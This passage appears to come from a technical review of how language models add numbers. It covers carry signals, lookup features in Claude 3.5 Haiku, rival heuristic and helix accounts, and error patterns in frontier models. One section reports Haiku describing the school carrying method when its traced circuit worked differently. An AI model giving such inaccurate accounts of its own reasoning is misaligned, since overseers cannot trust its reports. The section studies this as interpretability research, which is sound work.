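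*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes entries to a contest based on the benchmark, some of which searched for the signals with small neural networks instead of linear methods. Interventions found with more flexible methods may force the expected answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. *Parasite Features* (2026) identifies the apparent carry in Llama-3.1-8B as such a case. The model gets more than 99 percent of these two-digit sums right, so poor addition doesn't explain its failure to show a separate carry.

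A similar problem affects an experiment by Wen and colleagues on Qwen3-4B. They took sums of three numbers in which the column sum before the carry ends in 3, so the answer digit is 4 with a carry of 1 and 5 with a carry of 2. They calculated the average difference between the final-layer activations in these two cases and added it to the activations for individual sums, which changed the digit from 4 to 5. When the model had wrongly written 4 instead of 5, a smaller change was enough to correct it, as one would expect if such errors lie close to the threshold for a carry.

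But the two cases differ in the answer digit as well as in the carry, and in the final layer the model is about to write that digit. The push may have changed the digit from 4 to 5 directly, without changing the carry. One could check by applying it to a column whose sum ends in 6, where a carry of 1 makes the answer digit 7. The push should change that 7 to an 8 if it represents a larger carry, but not if it represents the digit 5.

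The experiment on Gemma-2-9B avoids this problem because the digit it produced was in neither of the original answers. Its result doesn't contradict the poor *MIB* scores for the smaller Gemma-2 2B, since the experiment replaced many neurons across four layers, while *MIB* looked for a signal in one layer at a time. The larger swap could have transferred the size of the tens column, and the model could then have computed the carry from it.

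Yan's probes and the *MIB* result don't conflict either. A probe succeeds if the activations contain enough information to work out the carry, and the operand digits are enough. The *MIB* test succeeds only if the model stores the carry separately from the digits and the answer, and uses that stored value when it writes the tens digit. A model that gets the answer directly from the digits could add correctly and pass the probe test but fail the *MIB* test.

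## Lookup tables in the addition circuit of Claude 3.5 Haiku

A model can add correctly without the stored carry that Mueller and colleagues looked for. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. One group of parts estimates that the sum is near 92, and another computes its last digit, 5. Together they give 95, and the researchers found no step that carries the 1 from 6+9=15.

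### Features, graphs and operand plots

A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, which makes circuits hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of Haiku's MLP blocks using 30 million units, called features. The training penalized the network for using many features at once, so only about 235 are active on a typical token. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 6.

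An attribution graph shows how the active features lead to one particular answer. Each arrow in it has a weight:

effect of feature A on feature B = activation of A × strength of the connection from A to B

The researchers remove the features and arrows that contribute least, then group similar features by hand.

In most tasks, researchers have to guess what a feature responds to from examples of text. For addition, they could check every case by running all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 and plotting each feature's activity on a grid with one operand on each axis. A feature for sums of a certain size appears as a diagonal band, because pairs with the same sum lie on a diagonal. A feature for first operands ending in 6 appears as ten parallel stripes, and one for a 6 and a 9 as last digits appears as a regular pattern of dots.

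The researchers used these plots to correct some mistakes. From text alone, they had taken the feature for 6 and 9 to be a feature for any sum ending in 5, since a 5 usually came next. The plots show the difference, because a feature for any sum ending in 5 would also respond to 7+8.

### Two paths to 95

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph has these main steps:

1. Early features pick out the last digit and the approximate size of each operand.
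2. On the exact path, the features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a lookup feature for that pair of digits. The lookup feature activates features for sums ending in 5.
3. On the approximate path, features for the sizes of the operands activate a lookup feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60". This activates features for sums near 92.
4. Both paths raise the scores of the answers that fit them. The number 95 fits both and wins.

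The circuit also has a path of intermediate precision, and features for sums ending in 95 appear late in the model. Almost no features represent the full answer before the last layers.

Ameisen and colleagues show that the model needs an intermediate step like the lookup features. A feature adds up the contributions from the two operands and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. If a feature responds to both 1+4 and 2+3 because they make 5, the contributions of 1, 4, 2 and 3 together exceed twice the threshold. The same four contributions also make up 1+3 and 2+4, so at least one of those pairs must pass the threshold too, although neither makes 5. So no feature can recognize a sum directly from the operands. A feature for a single pair of digits doesn't have this problem, and a later feature can combine all the pairs that give the same last digit. In Haiku, the features for "say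 a number ending in 5" receive input from the lookup features for 6+9, 7+8 and so on.

### How accurate the estimate has to be

Ameisen and colleagues don't report how large an error the estimate can have. The following is a derivation from a simplified version of their description, in which the last digit is always right and the model chooses

answer = the number closest to the estimate that ends in the correct digit

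For 36+59, the candidates include 85, 95 and 105. The candidate closest to an estimate of 92 is 95, which is the answer. Any estimate between 90 and 100 gives the same result, because the answer is right as long as the estimate is off by less than 5.

If the estimate is off by a little more than 5, the answer is wrong by exactly 10. For 36+59, the model would write 85 or 105. The 85 would look like a forgotten carry, even though this method doesn't use carries.

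The tolerance is the same for every sum, so the fragile sums are those with poor estimates. To give an idea of which sums these might be, the table compares estimates from operands rounded to the nearest ten and to the nearest five.

| Sum | Estimate from tens | Answer | Estimate from fives | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26+34=60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 26+37=63 | 70 | 73 (wrong) | 60 | 63 |
| 23+34=57 | 50 | 47 (wrong) | 60 | 57 |
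| 36+59=95 | 100 | 95 or 105 (tie) | 95 | 95 |

In 26+34, rounding to tens raises one operand and lowers the other, so the errors cancel. In 26+37 and 23+34, it moves both operands in the same direction, so the errors add. Rounding to tens would give a wrong answer for about 21 percent of all pairs and a tie for another 10 percent. Rounding to fives would never fail, because each operand would be off by at most 2 and the estimate by at most 4.

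Haiku got all of these sums right, so its estimate must be better than rounding to tens. Ameisen and colleagues also studied an 18-layer research model that had less precise features and got 98.6 percent right. If the derivation holds, most of that model's mistakes should be off by exactly 10 and occur where the errors for both operands are in the same direction.

Sums close to the threshold for a carry should not be especially prone to error. In school addition, 36+53=89 and 36+54=90 differ by a carry, but the circuit can use an estimate of 90 for both, since the closest number ending in 9 is 89 and the closest ending in 0 is 90. Undecided columns, where the digits sum to 9 and a carry depends on the column to the right, cause no special difficulty either. For example, an estimate of 400 gives 401 for 246+155 and 398 for 246+152.

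This only helps if the model can use the last digit when it chooses the first. A model that writes one digit at a time has to start with 3 or 4, and an estimate of 400 is right at the boundary between them. Llama-3-8B writes three digits as one token, which could explain why it handled undecided columns so much better than Mistral and Gemma, which write one digit at a time. But no one seems to have traced these two paths for three-digit sums in Llama, and estimating 400 to within 5 takes more relative precision than estimating 95 to within 5.

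The estimate of the sum still has to contain the information in the carry. In 30+50=80 and 35+55=90, the operands have the same tens digits and the sums have the same last digit, so the estimate has to reflect the size of the units as well as the tens. An answer of 90 rather than 80 implies a carry, but the model doesn't need to store the carry separately. In the small transformers trained only on sums, by contrast, researchers could find the carry as a separate signal and swap it.

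### Suppressing one path at a time

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues changed features inside Haiku itself. They set all the features in a group to the negative of their normal values, a stronger change than switching them off, and observed the effect on later features and the answer.

Suppressing the features for either last digit shut down the exact path and left the approximate path mostly intact. Suppressing the features for approximate size did the reverse. This resembles a double dissociation, but the two paths are parts of one route. Each supplies part of the answer to 36+59, so the input doesn't have to determine which one is used.

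When the researchers suppressed the "ends in 6" features, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the units and kept the tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing the "ends in 9" features should have given 92, because 6+6=12, but the model answered 91. The researchers warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

The 98 is also hard to explain with the derivation above, because the number ending in 8 that is closest to 92 is 88. Either "near 92" is too rough a label, or the path of intermediate precision also helps determine the tens digit.

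Suppressing the lookup feature for 6 and 9 spread the answer over a range of about five numbers. A range that narrow contains at most one number with any given last digit, so the estimate was still accurate enough for the last digit to determine the answer.

### The same table in citations and accounts

Haiku also uses the lookup feature for 6 and 9 outside arithmetic questions. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, searched ordinary text for places where it was active and often found a reason to expect a number ending in 5:

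- In a table of astronomical measurements, one measurement begins at minute 6. Earlier ones lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the model predicts that this one ends at minute 45.
- In a table of business costs, the cost rises from $26,880 to $35,820, so the thousands go from 26 to 35.
- In a list of references, an article appears in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model has to supply the year, 1995.

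The sum in the last example is implicit. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959+36=1995, but the reference doesn't mention 1959, so the model has to supply it. The graph contains features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0, along with five features also seen in simple sums.

A model could also have memorized this reference, since other articles may cite the same paper. Lindsey and colleagues therefore replaced the lookup feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which ends in 8, as 9+9=18 does. So even if the model had seen the reference before, its answer depended on the addition table. Most of the lookup feature's effect passed through the later features for sums, as in plain arithmetic.

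Haiku can also use the result of a lookup as an intermediate step. Given "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", it correctly continues with 27. The features for 4+5 push the model towards outputting 9, but they also activate features that use the 9 in a further calculation when the text shows that a multiplication follows. This evidence comes from a graph and is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that different calculations share the same table.

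### A table inside a procedure

Like the IBM 1620, Haiku looks up 6+9 but computes 36+59. It combines the stored last digit with an estimate of the total instead of carrying, and the same steps work for many other sums.

If order doesn't matter, a table of last-digit pairs needs 55 entries to cover all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, while a table of whole sums would need 5,050. For example, one entry can serve all 200 pairs in which one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. In a table of whole sums, each feature would show up as only one or two dots on the grid.

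The approximate path is less clearly general than the last-digit path. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the operands, so a table of last digits works for numbers of any length. The approximate path also uses lookup features, but for pairs of approximate sizes, such as 36 and 60, and these work only for the sizes they cover. The two-digit results therefore can't show that Haiku has a method for adding numbers of any length.

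The lookup features bear on whether carries change the steps the model uses. The entry for 6 and 9 is active only in sums with a carry out of the units, and the entry for 2 and 4 only in sums without one. A circuit search that compared 36+59 with 32+54 would therefore find different lookup features, even though both sums go through the same steps. It would find similar differences between two sums with carries, such as 36+59 and 37+58.

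Neither paper compares common operands with rare ones. In a shared lookup table, common and rare numbers with the same last digit use the same entry, though the model could still read the common ones more reliably.

### What the model says about its method

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for 36+59 in one word and then asked how it had got the answer. It described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. But the graph for the one-word answer contained the same features as before, including those for the lookup and the estimate.

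Anthropic's article for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), suggests a reason for the mismatch. The model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, which usually describe the school method. It learned to add without showing its working separately, as training adjusted its weights until its answers were right, and nothing in this process would make its explanation match its method.

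A model's explanation of how it adds is therefore poor evidence of whether it carries. It may still carry when it writes out its working, because the written digits become part of the text it continues from.

### What the graphs leave out

The features belong to a replacement for Haiku's MLP blocks that reproduces their outputs with an average error of 21.7 percent on a standard measure. The graphs include this error as extra nodes that nobody can interpret, and these nodes could in principle hide a carry. The replacement could also reach the same outputs by different steps than the original blocks do.

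Each graph describes only one prompt. For addition, Ameisen and colleagues partly addressed this limitation by examining the connections between features across all 10,000 sums, and found the same general structure. Across all kinds of text, the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases.

The largest gap in this analysis is that it does not explain Haiku's attention patterns. The method copies them and keeps them fixed, even during the interventions. The graphs therefore show what information moves from the operands to the "=" sign, but not why the attention heads move it. In Mistral and Gemma, carrying depends on heads that attend to the next column. If a head in Haiku attended to different positions when there was a carry, the graph would not show that change as a step.

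Ameisen and colleagues usually tried each intervention over several ranges of layers and reported the range with the largest effect. The way the intervention works almost guarantees the immediate effect of one feature on the next, so the changed answers, such as 98 and 1998, are better evidence than the changes in neighbouring features.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found part of this structure without a replacement model, using the original neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. For each of the ten possible last digits, at least one neuron's contribution to the answer separated sums with that digit from other sums very well. Other neurons seemed to track the tens digit, but they were less precise and may instead estimate the size of the whole sum. These findings match Haiku's two kinds of sum feature, which makes it unlikely that those features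 are just artifacts of the replacement model. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* broadly confirmed the method on a different task, comparing numbers in the older model GPT-2, but found hints that replacement models may divide up a mechanism differently.

People are still needed to turn features into a readable account. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a system that automatically labelled and grouped the features for about 200 addition prompts. The groups had names like "plus sign" and "digit tokens". Almost none described a step in the arithmetic, yet they scored well on standard tests of such labels.

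Grouping features by their effects works better. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, did this for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and found groups for sums near 42 and for even sums, among others. They then switched off each of the 57 groups in the circuit for 18+24, one at a time. The top answer was always 42, and doubling each group's activity didn't change it either. Switching off one of the groups for even sums raised the probabilities of 41 and 43 to only 2.8 and 1.5 percent. Llama may spread the computation over more overlapping groups than Haiku does, but the experiments aren't directly comparable, because the changes in Haiku were stronger.

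## Two rival accounts of addition in pretrained models

Llama 3.1 8B has neurons for even sums and for sums near 42, which fit either of two accounts of how pretrained models add. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue that a model uses a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that give the answer only in combination. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue that a model places numbers on circles and adds them by rotation, much as five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Both teams studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, so they are trying to explain much the same mechanisms.

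### Neurons that respond to simple patterns

Nikankin and colleagues first looked for the parts of Llama-3-8B that matter for problems such as 226−68, with operands up to 300. They replaced the activation of one attention head or MLP block at a time with its activation on an unrelated problem, such as 21+17, and measured how far the output shifted towards the unrelated problem's answer. The resulting circuit for addition has all the MLP blocks but only six attention heads, with a faithfulness of 0.97. Three of the heads copy the two operands and the operator to the last position.

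A probe could read the answer only at that position and only from layer 16 on, so the researchers concentrated on the MLP blocks of the later layers. Patching one neuron at a time, they found that 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5 percent, were enough for correct answers. They then plotted each neuron's activity for all pairs of operands and sorted the patterns into five types:

- **Range:** an operand or the result lies between two values, such as 150 and 180.
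- **Remainder:** an operand or the result leaves a certain remainder, such as 2 when divided by 5.
- **Digit pattern:** an operand or the result has certain digits, such as a 6 in the tens place.
- **Identical operands:** the two operands are equal.
- **Multiple results:** the answer is one of two to four unrelated numbers. This type occurs only in division.

A program assigned 91 percent of the important neurons to at least one type. A neuron qualified for a type if the problems that activated it most overlapped by at least 60 percent with those that fit the type's rule. This threshold is strict for a narrow rule, but for "the first operand is even", a neuron with no pattern would reach 50 percent. The case for the account therefore depends more on the ablations than on the sorting.

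### How several neurons favour one answer

For 117+147=264, one neuron in layer 31 is active when the result is between about 240 and 270, and raises the scores of numbers in that region. Another neuron in the same layer is active when the result has a 6 in the tens place, and mainly raises the scores of numbers that end in 63 or 64. The table adds a hypothetical third neuron of the remainder type and shows how many of the three raise each candidate's score.

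| Candidate | Between 240 and 270 | Ends in 63 or 64 | Remainder 4 when divided by 5 | Neurons in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 264 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 263 | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| 259 | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| 164 | no | yes | yes | 2 |
| 265 | yes | no | no | 1 |

Each of the three neurons promotes several numbers, but 264 is the only one they all promote. Other neurons provide intermediate information without promoting an answer. For example, a neuron in layer 17 responds to operands that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, as 117 and 147 both do. Later neurons could use this to compute that the sum leaves a remainder of 4.

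To test the account, Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the neurons of one heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from 95 percent, on problems that fit the heuristic, and by less on other problems. They also disabled, for each problem, neurons whose rules it fit, and this lowered accuracy much more than disabling the same number of neurons with unrelated rules. With 25 matching neurons disabled per layer, Pythia-6.9B got almost every problem wrong.

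Pythia's saved checkpoints make it possible to check whether the heuristics replaced an earlier method. The final set of neurons formed gradually between 23,000 and 143,000 training steps, and disabling the matching neurons was about as harmful at every stage. There was no sign that the model had first relied on stored answers, but the analysis began only when the model was already fairly good at arithmetic.

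The evidence that models lack a proper algorithm is weaker. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama-3-8B got wrong with 50 it got right. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons, but these neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total. A proper algorithm running on imprecise neurons could fail in the same way.

### Numbers on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark began with the representation of numbers and limited the operands to 0 to 99. They found that the residual stream at an operand's position closely follows a formula with nine terms:

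h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

Here a is the number, h(a) is the residual stream, and C is a matrix fitted to the model. The first term places the numbers along a line. Each cosine and sine pair places them on a circle with period T, so a and a + T land on the same point. A circle stretched along a line is a helix, so the researchers call the structure a generalized helix.

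To add two numbers, the model would add their angles on every circle. They call this the Clock algorithm, a name that other researchers had given to a similar method in small transformers. For 36+59, the angles are:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of the angles | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | ends in 5 |
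| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The circle with period 100 would be enough if its angles were exact, but 95 and 94 are only 3.6 degrees apart on it. They are on opposite sides of the circle with period 2. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same trade-off in a small transformer, where a slow circle gives a broad peak around the right answer and faster circles give sharp peaks at several answers.

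A simplified calculation shows which wrong answers to expect. If all four circles count equally, the score of a candidate c is

score(c) = sum over T of cos(2π(c − a − b)/T)

For 36+59, the right answer, 95, scores 4.00. Its neighbours 94 and 96 score 1.12, but 85 and 105 score 3.81 because they match 95 on every circle except the slowest. GPT-J's mistakes fit this pattern. Of its wrong answers that were numbers, 45.7 percent were exactly 10 too small and 27.9 percent were exactly 10 too large.

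### No carry, up to a point

Column addition needs a carry because the tens digits of 36 and 59 leave out the units. On the circle with period 100, the angle of 36 already includes the 6 and the angle of 59 includes the 9, so their sum includes the extra ten. The circle with period 10 passes a full turn and drops that ten, which doesn't affect the last digit. As with Haiku's estimate of the total, the circle with period 100 only has to be accurate to within 5, or 18 degrees, as long as the last digit is right, whether or not any columns are undecided.

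When the sum passes 100, the slow circle alone no longer identifies it. For 67+58=125, the circle ends up at 90 degrees, the same place as for 25. The model needs something else to tell the two apart, such as the linear term or a circle with a longer period. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that many neurons affect the answer's score in waves with a period of about 200, which could separate 125 from 25. They also found a sharp break at 100 in how GPT-J represents numbers, so their results for two-digit operands may not apply to larger ones.

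Numbers that span several tokens raise a further problem because the model has to connect the tokens. The researchers point out that a model such as Gemma-2-9B, which writes one digit at a time, needs additional steps.

### How much the clock explains

In GPT-J, attention heads mainly in layers 9 to 14 move the two operands' helices to the last position. The MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later blocks turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the representation by patching. Restoring the real activation of the first operand raised the right answer's score by 8.34, and restoring only the helix's approximation raised it by 7.21, or 86 percent as much. A polynomial with a similar number of terms raised it by 3.09. The helix also worked for numbers left out of the fit, but not when the researchers shuffled the numbers before fitting.

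They then studied individual neurons and found that about 1 percent of GPT-J's neurons were enough to answer 80 percent of the problems. Replacing these neurons' inputs with fitted periodic functions of a, b and a+b preserved roughly 75 percent of the performance.

They could not find the step that turns two helices into the helix of the sum, though they suspect that the model uses an identity such as cos(a+b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b). The helix for the sum also explained less in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models, and they accept that the clock may be one of several methods working together.

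Their interventions are important because a periodic pattern alone proves little. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou et al., 2026) found periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every model it examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. One older type of network had a stronger period-10 pattern than a transformer trained on the same text, yet a linear probe reading last digits from the older network's embeddings did no better than chance. When the researchers replaced each number in the training text with one drawn at random according to overall frequency, a transformer still developed the pattern, but probes could no longer read remainders from it. Number frequencies alone can therefore produce the pattern, but a usable representation depends on the contexts in which numbers appear.

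### Separate digits or whole numbers

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, also found circles, but propose one for each digit. They trained probes on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to read each digit of a number as a position on a circle with ten places. The probes got every digit right for about 91 percent of unseen numbers in Llama and 92 percent in Mistral. Probes for most other bases scored 20 percent or less, and reading the whole value from a single circle almost never worked.

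A model that represents each digit on a separate circle has to handle carries when it adds. On a circle for the tens digit, 36 is at 108 degrees and 59 is at 180 degrees. The angles add up to 288 degrees, which represents 8, so the model needs a carry from the ones digits to get 9. On the circle with period 100, the same addition gives 95 without a carry.

The probes can't show whether the model has a separate circle for the tens digit or a circle with period 100. The numbers from 30 to 39 occupy their own arc of the circle with period 100, so a probe could read the tens digit from that circle too. Levy and Geva also flipped a digit to the opposite side of its circle while the model answered problems such as 375+0. Flipping the tens digit should change 375 to 325. These interventions produced exactly the intended number in 10 to 15 percent of cases, far above the chance rate of 0.1 percent,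 and came close in about half. But half a turn on the circle with period 100 also changes 75 to 25, so a change from 375 to 325 is consistent with either circle.

The evidence from mistakes is also ambiguous. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. This suggests that it got individual digits wrong, but the clock account also predicts errors of 10.

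The swap in *Modular Arithmetic* favoured answers like 572 over answers like 582. Its results could distinguish the two accounts if researchers sorted them by the difference between the old and new units digits. When the original answer is 578 and the new units digit is 2, a model that keeps the tens digit separate would write 572, while a model that keeps an estimate near 578 and picks the closest number ending in 2 would write 582. When the units digits differ by less than 5, both methods predict the same answer, so only pairs with a larger difference are informative. The published averages don't separate those pairs from the rest.

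### The same neurons in words and code

The heuristic neurons could contribute to addition in general or only to expressions with a plus sign. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama 3 models the same problems written as bare expressions, Python code and word problems. They identified the most important neurons for each form and kept those common to all three.

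In Llama-3-8B, the lists agreed best when they contained the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. For addition, taking between 100 and 500 neurons per layer from each list gave enough shared neurons to preserve nearly all of the later MLP blocks' contribution. Disabling the shared neurons quickly destroyed performance, while disabling the same number of random neurons had little effect.

The researchers then took problems that the model solved in one form but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 percent of the failed additions and subtractions, and 80 to 85 percent of the multiplications. They conclude that the model uses one circuit for all three forms and that failures come from how strongly its neurons are active.

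The result supports a narrower conclusion, because the transfer may only copy a finished answer, which would work even if the model had reached that answer by different steps. Both runs have the same operands and therefore the same correct answer, and the copied neurons are in the layers where the answer appears. The neurons' types also make this explanation plausible, since 808 of the shared addition neurons matched a digit pattern in the result and only 222 matched one in an operand.

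Naganna and colleagues also classified each shared neuron in each form. For addition, 53.9 percent received exactly the same classification in all three forms, and the average across the four operations was 30.6 percent. The classifications overlapped much more than chance would predict, so most neurons kept at least a similar function. Some neurons may have changed classification because they were close to the 60 percent cut-off.

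### Six months after August

The strongest evidence that the two accounts are compatible comes from questions about the calendar. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It does this even though it represents months on a circle, which it might be expected to rotate instead. It uses the same method for weekdays and hours.

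They showed this by copying signals between tasks at layer 18:

1. Copying the sum from "6+8=" into any question about months made the model tend to answer February.
2. Copying the signal from "six months after August" into an unrelated addition made it tend to answer 14.

Across all the month questions, the second kind of swap gave the predicted number in more than 60 percent of cases, counting answers that were too large by exactly 100, such as 114. One would expect this ambiguity from circles with periods up to 100. When the model answered a month question wrongly, as with twenty months after October, the copied signal still gave the correct sum, here 30, in 63 percent of cases. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

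Most of layer 18's contribution to this comes from 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of the neurons in its MLP block. Disabling them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 percent. Disabling all the other neurons in the block reduced it only to 86 percent, mostly because of errors on sums of two large operands.

Each of the 28 neurons is active in a pattern that repeats every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers, and it writes to the circle with the same period. One of the two neurons with period 2 responds when the sum is odd and the other when it is even. Disabling both on questions about months shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours.

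Feucht and colleagues also changed the model's answers by rotating the circles directly, but only after they enlarged the circles to ten times their natural size. The researchers call their story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason in Goodfire's explainer for general readers, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. They studied one model and did not work out how it converts 14 to February.

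### One mechanism at two levels

Individually, the neurons in layer 18 look like heuristics. A wave with period 2 separates even from odd numbers, a wave with period 10 is high for numbers that share a last digit, and a wave with period 100 is high over a broad range of numbers. Together, the neurons for one period push the output to the correct angle on the circle for that period.

One neuron with period 5 shows how a simple response can be a step in the rotation. On questions about hours, it multiplies two signals, one for a starting hour that is a multiple of 5 and one for an offset that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. It works much like one of Haiku's lookup features, but with remainders instead of last digits. In ordinary addition, the neurons mix the two operands more thoroughly, so they don't separate neatly into one signal per operand.

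*Modular Arithmetic* similarly suggests that heuristic neurons may be fragments of circuits for single digits. Its small study of Llama 3 8B found a neuron for even results in the units circuit and one for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds circuit.

The usual division between heuristics and algorithms is not clear-cut. In a review of earlier work, Yan counts the clock as evidence for an algorithm but an earlier finding of similar periodic features as evidence for heuristics. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) notes that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in one model.

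The two accounts still disagree in part. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons for remainders that don't match any circle in the helix, including a subtraction neuron that responds more strongly to multiples of 8. They also found neurons for identical operands. The clock does not explain these neurons, although they may matter little for addition.

The accounts disagree more deeply about coverage, because rotation treats all numbers alike, whereas separately learned rules could have gaps. The label "bag" fits if Llama's last-digit neurons leave some of the hundred digit pairs unsupported and the model fails on those pairs, but it understates how systematic the neurons are if they handle all pairs equally well. Failed problems had more matching neurons than solved ones, which is evidence against gaps, but nobody seems to have checked the digit pairs one by one.

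### What the accounts predict for carries

None of the five heuristic types refers to a carry. The sums 112+152 and 117+147 both make 264, and all four operands leave 2 when divided by 5, so both sums fit the patterns in the earlier example, but only 117+147 has a carry. A neuron for a 6 in the tens place of the result would have to respond both to 1+5 without a carry and to 1+4 with one. If it responded only to 1+5, sums with a carry would get less support. Nikankin and colleagues did not compare sums with and without a carry, but they already have each neuron's activity for every pair of operands up to 300, so the check would need no new experiment.

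Under the clock account, a carry should make no difference. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this in GPT-J with a check that was missing for GPT-3's apparent carry errors. They found no significant link between a carry out of the units and answers that were too small by 10. GPT-J got about 1,950 of the 10,000 sums wrong, and more than half of these wrong answers were numbers, so a strong link would have been visible.

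They attribute the errors to how the model reads its answer from the circles. Numbers that differ by 10 receive similar scores, and GPT-J generally gives smaller numbers higher scores, which would make errors of −10 more common than errors of +10. Smaller numbers are also more common in text, so this may be another case of the bias towards common outputs.

The result doesn't conflict with the carry heads in Mistral and Gemma-7B, because those models output one digit at a time, while GPT-J outputs the whole answer to these sums as one token.

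### What they predict for rare operands

Neither account implies that a model switches to another method for rare operands. Under the heuristic account, a neuron might respond to numbers from 100 to 200 or to numbers ending in 3, and both groups include common and rare operands. Rare operands would cause more errors if some of these neurons failed to respond to them. Under the clock account, errors would increase if the model placed rare operands less precisely on its circles. On the circle with period 10, a combined error of more than 18 degrees in the two operands would change the last digit.

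Kadlčík and colleagues repaired imprecise number embeddings, and their results support the clock account's prediction that precision is linked to errors. The results do not support a link between precision and frequency.

No one seems to have tested either prediction for rare operands. GPT-J would be a convenient model for this because its training text is public, Razeghi and colleagues have counted the numbers in that text, and Kantamneni and Tegmark have fitted the model's helix. Researchers could measure how far each operand lies from its expected place on the helix and compare that distance with the operand's frequency and error rate. They would have to control for size and roundness, as in any comparison of common and rare numbers.

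Levy and Geva argue separately against whole-sum lookup in newer models. Llama 3 8B correctly added seven two-digit numbers about half the time, and there are around 10¹⁴ such problems, far more than any training text could contain. This rules out a table of complete sums for that task, but a model could still store answers to common two-operand sums.

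## Carry errors in frontier models and in written working

A model can't have stored the answers to random 20-digit sums, so when it gets them right, it must be using some procedure, and its mistakes give clues to how that procedure works. In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google collected mistakes from Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three other models, all from 2025 or earlier. For every length from 1 to 100 digits, they drew 100 random pairs of operands and asked each model to give only the sum.

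Every model lost accuracy as the numbers got longer, and most already made some mistakes at 20 digits. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code did much better, usually by writing a short Python program. It still gave wrong answers when it skipped the program or miscopied the result.

### Shifted operands and borderline carries

Two kinds of error account for most of the mistakes. One is misalignment, in which the model adds as if one operand were shifted relative to the other. For example, 555555 plus 123456 is 679011, but a model that shifts the second operand one place to the left adds 1234560 and gets 1790115. Bie and colleagues counted a wrong answer as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched a sum with one operand shifted by up to ten places. A random answer would pass this test about once in 50,000 times.

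The other kind of error is a wrong carry in a borderline column. Bie and colleagues include the incoming carry in their column sums, which we will call column totals. A column is borderline if its total is 9, just too low to produce a carry, or 10, just high enough. In 246+155=401, the tens total is 4+5+1=10, and an answer that starts with 3 has missed the carry. In 246+152=398, the tens total is 9, and an answer that starts with 4 has an unneeded carry. Only the first wrong digit from the left counts, because models write the answer from left to right.

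Together, the two kinds explain 87.9 percent of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9 percent of GPT-5's and 92.4 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Most of Claude's errors were borderline carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments.

Wrong digits that were off by one appeared mostly next to totals of 9 and 10. If they had been scattered at random, only about one in ten would have met the definition of a borderline carry error. A model that occasionally forgot to carry would also fail as often at a total of 15 as at a total of 10. The models therefore handle most carries well and make errors mainly where a small change in the total would change whether to carry.

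### The three-digit rhythm in GPT-5

GPT-5 was noticeably more accurate when the number of digits in the operands was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer splits a number into groups of three digits from the left, so other lengths leave a shorter token at the end. A 13-digit number, for example, becomes four three-digit tokens and a single digit.

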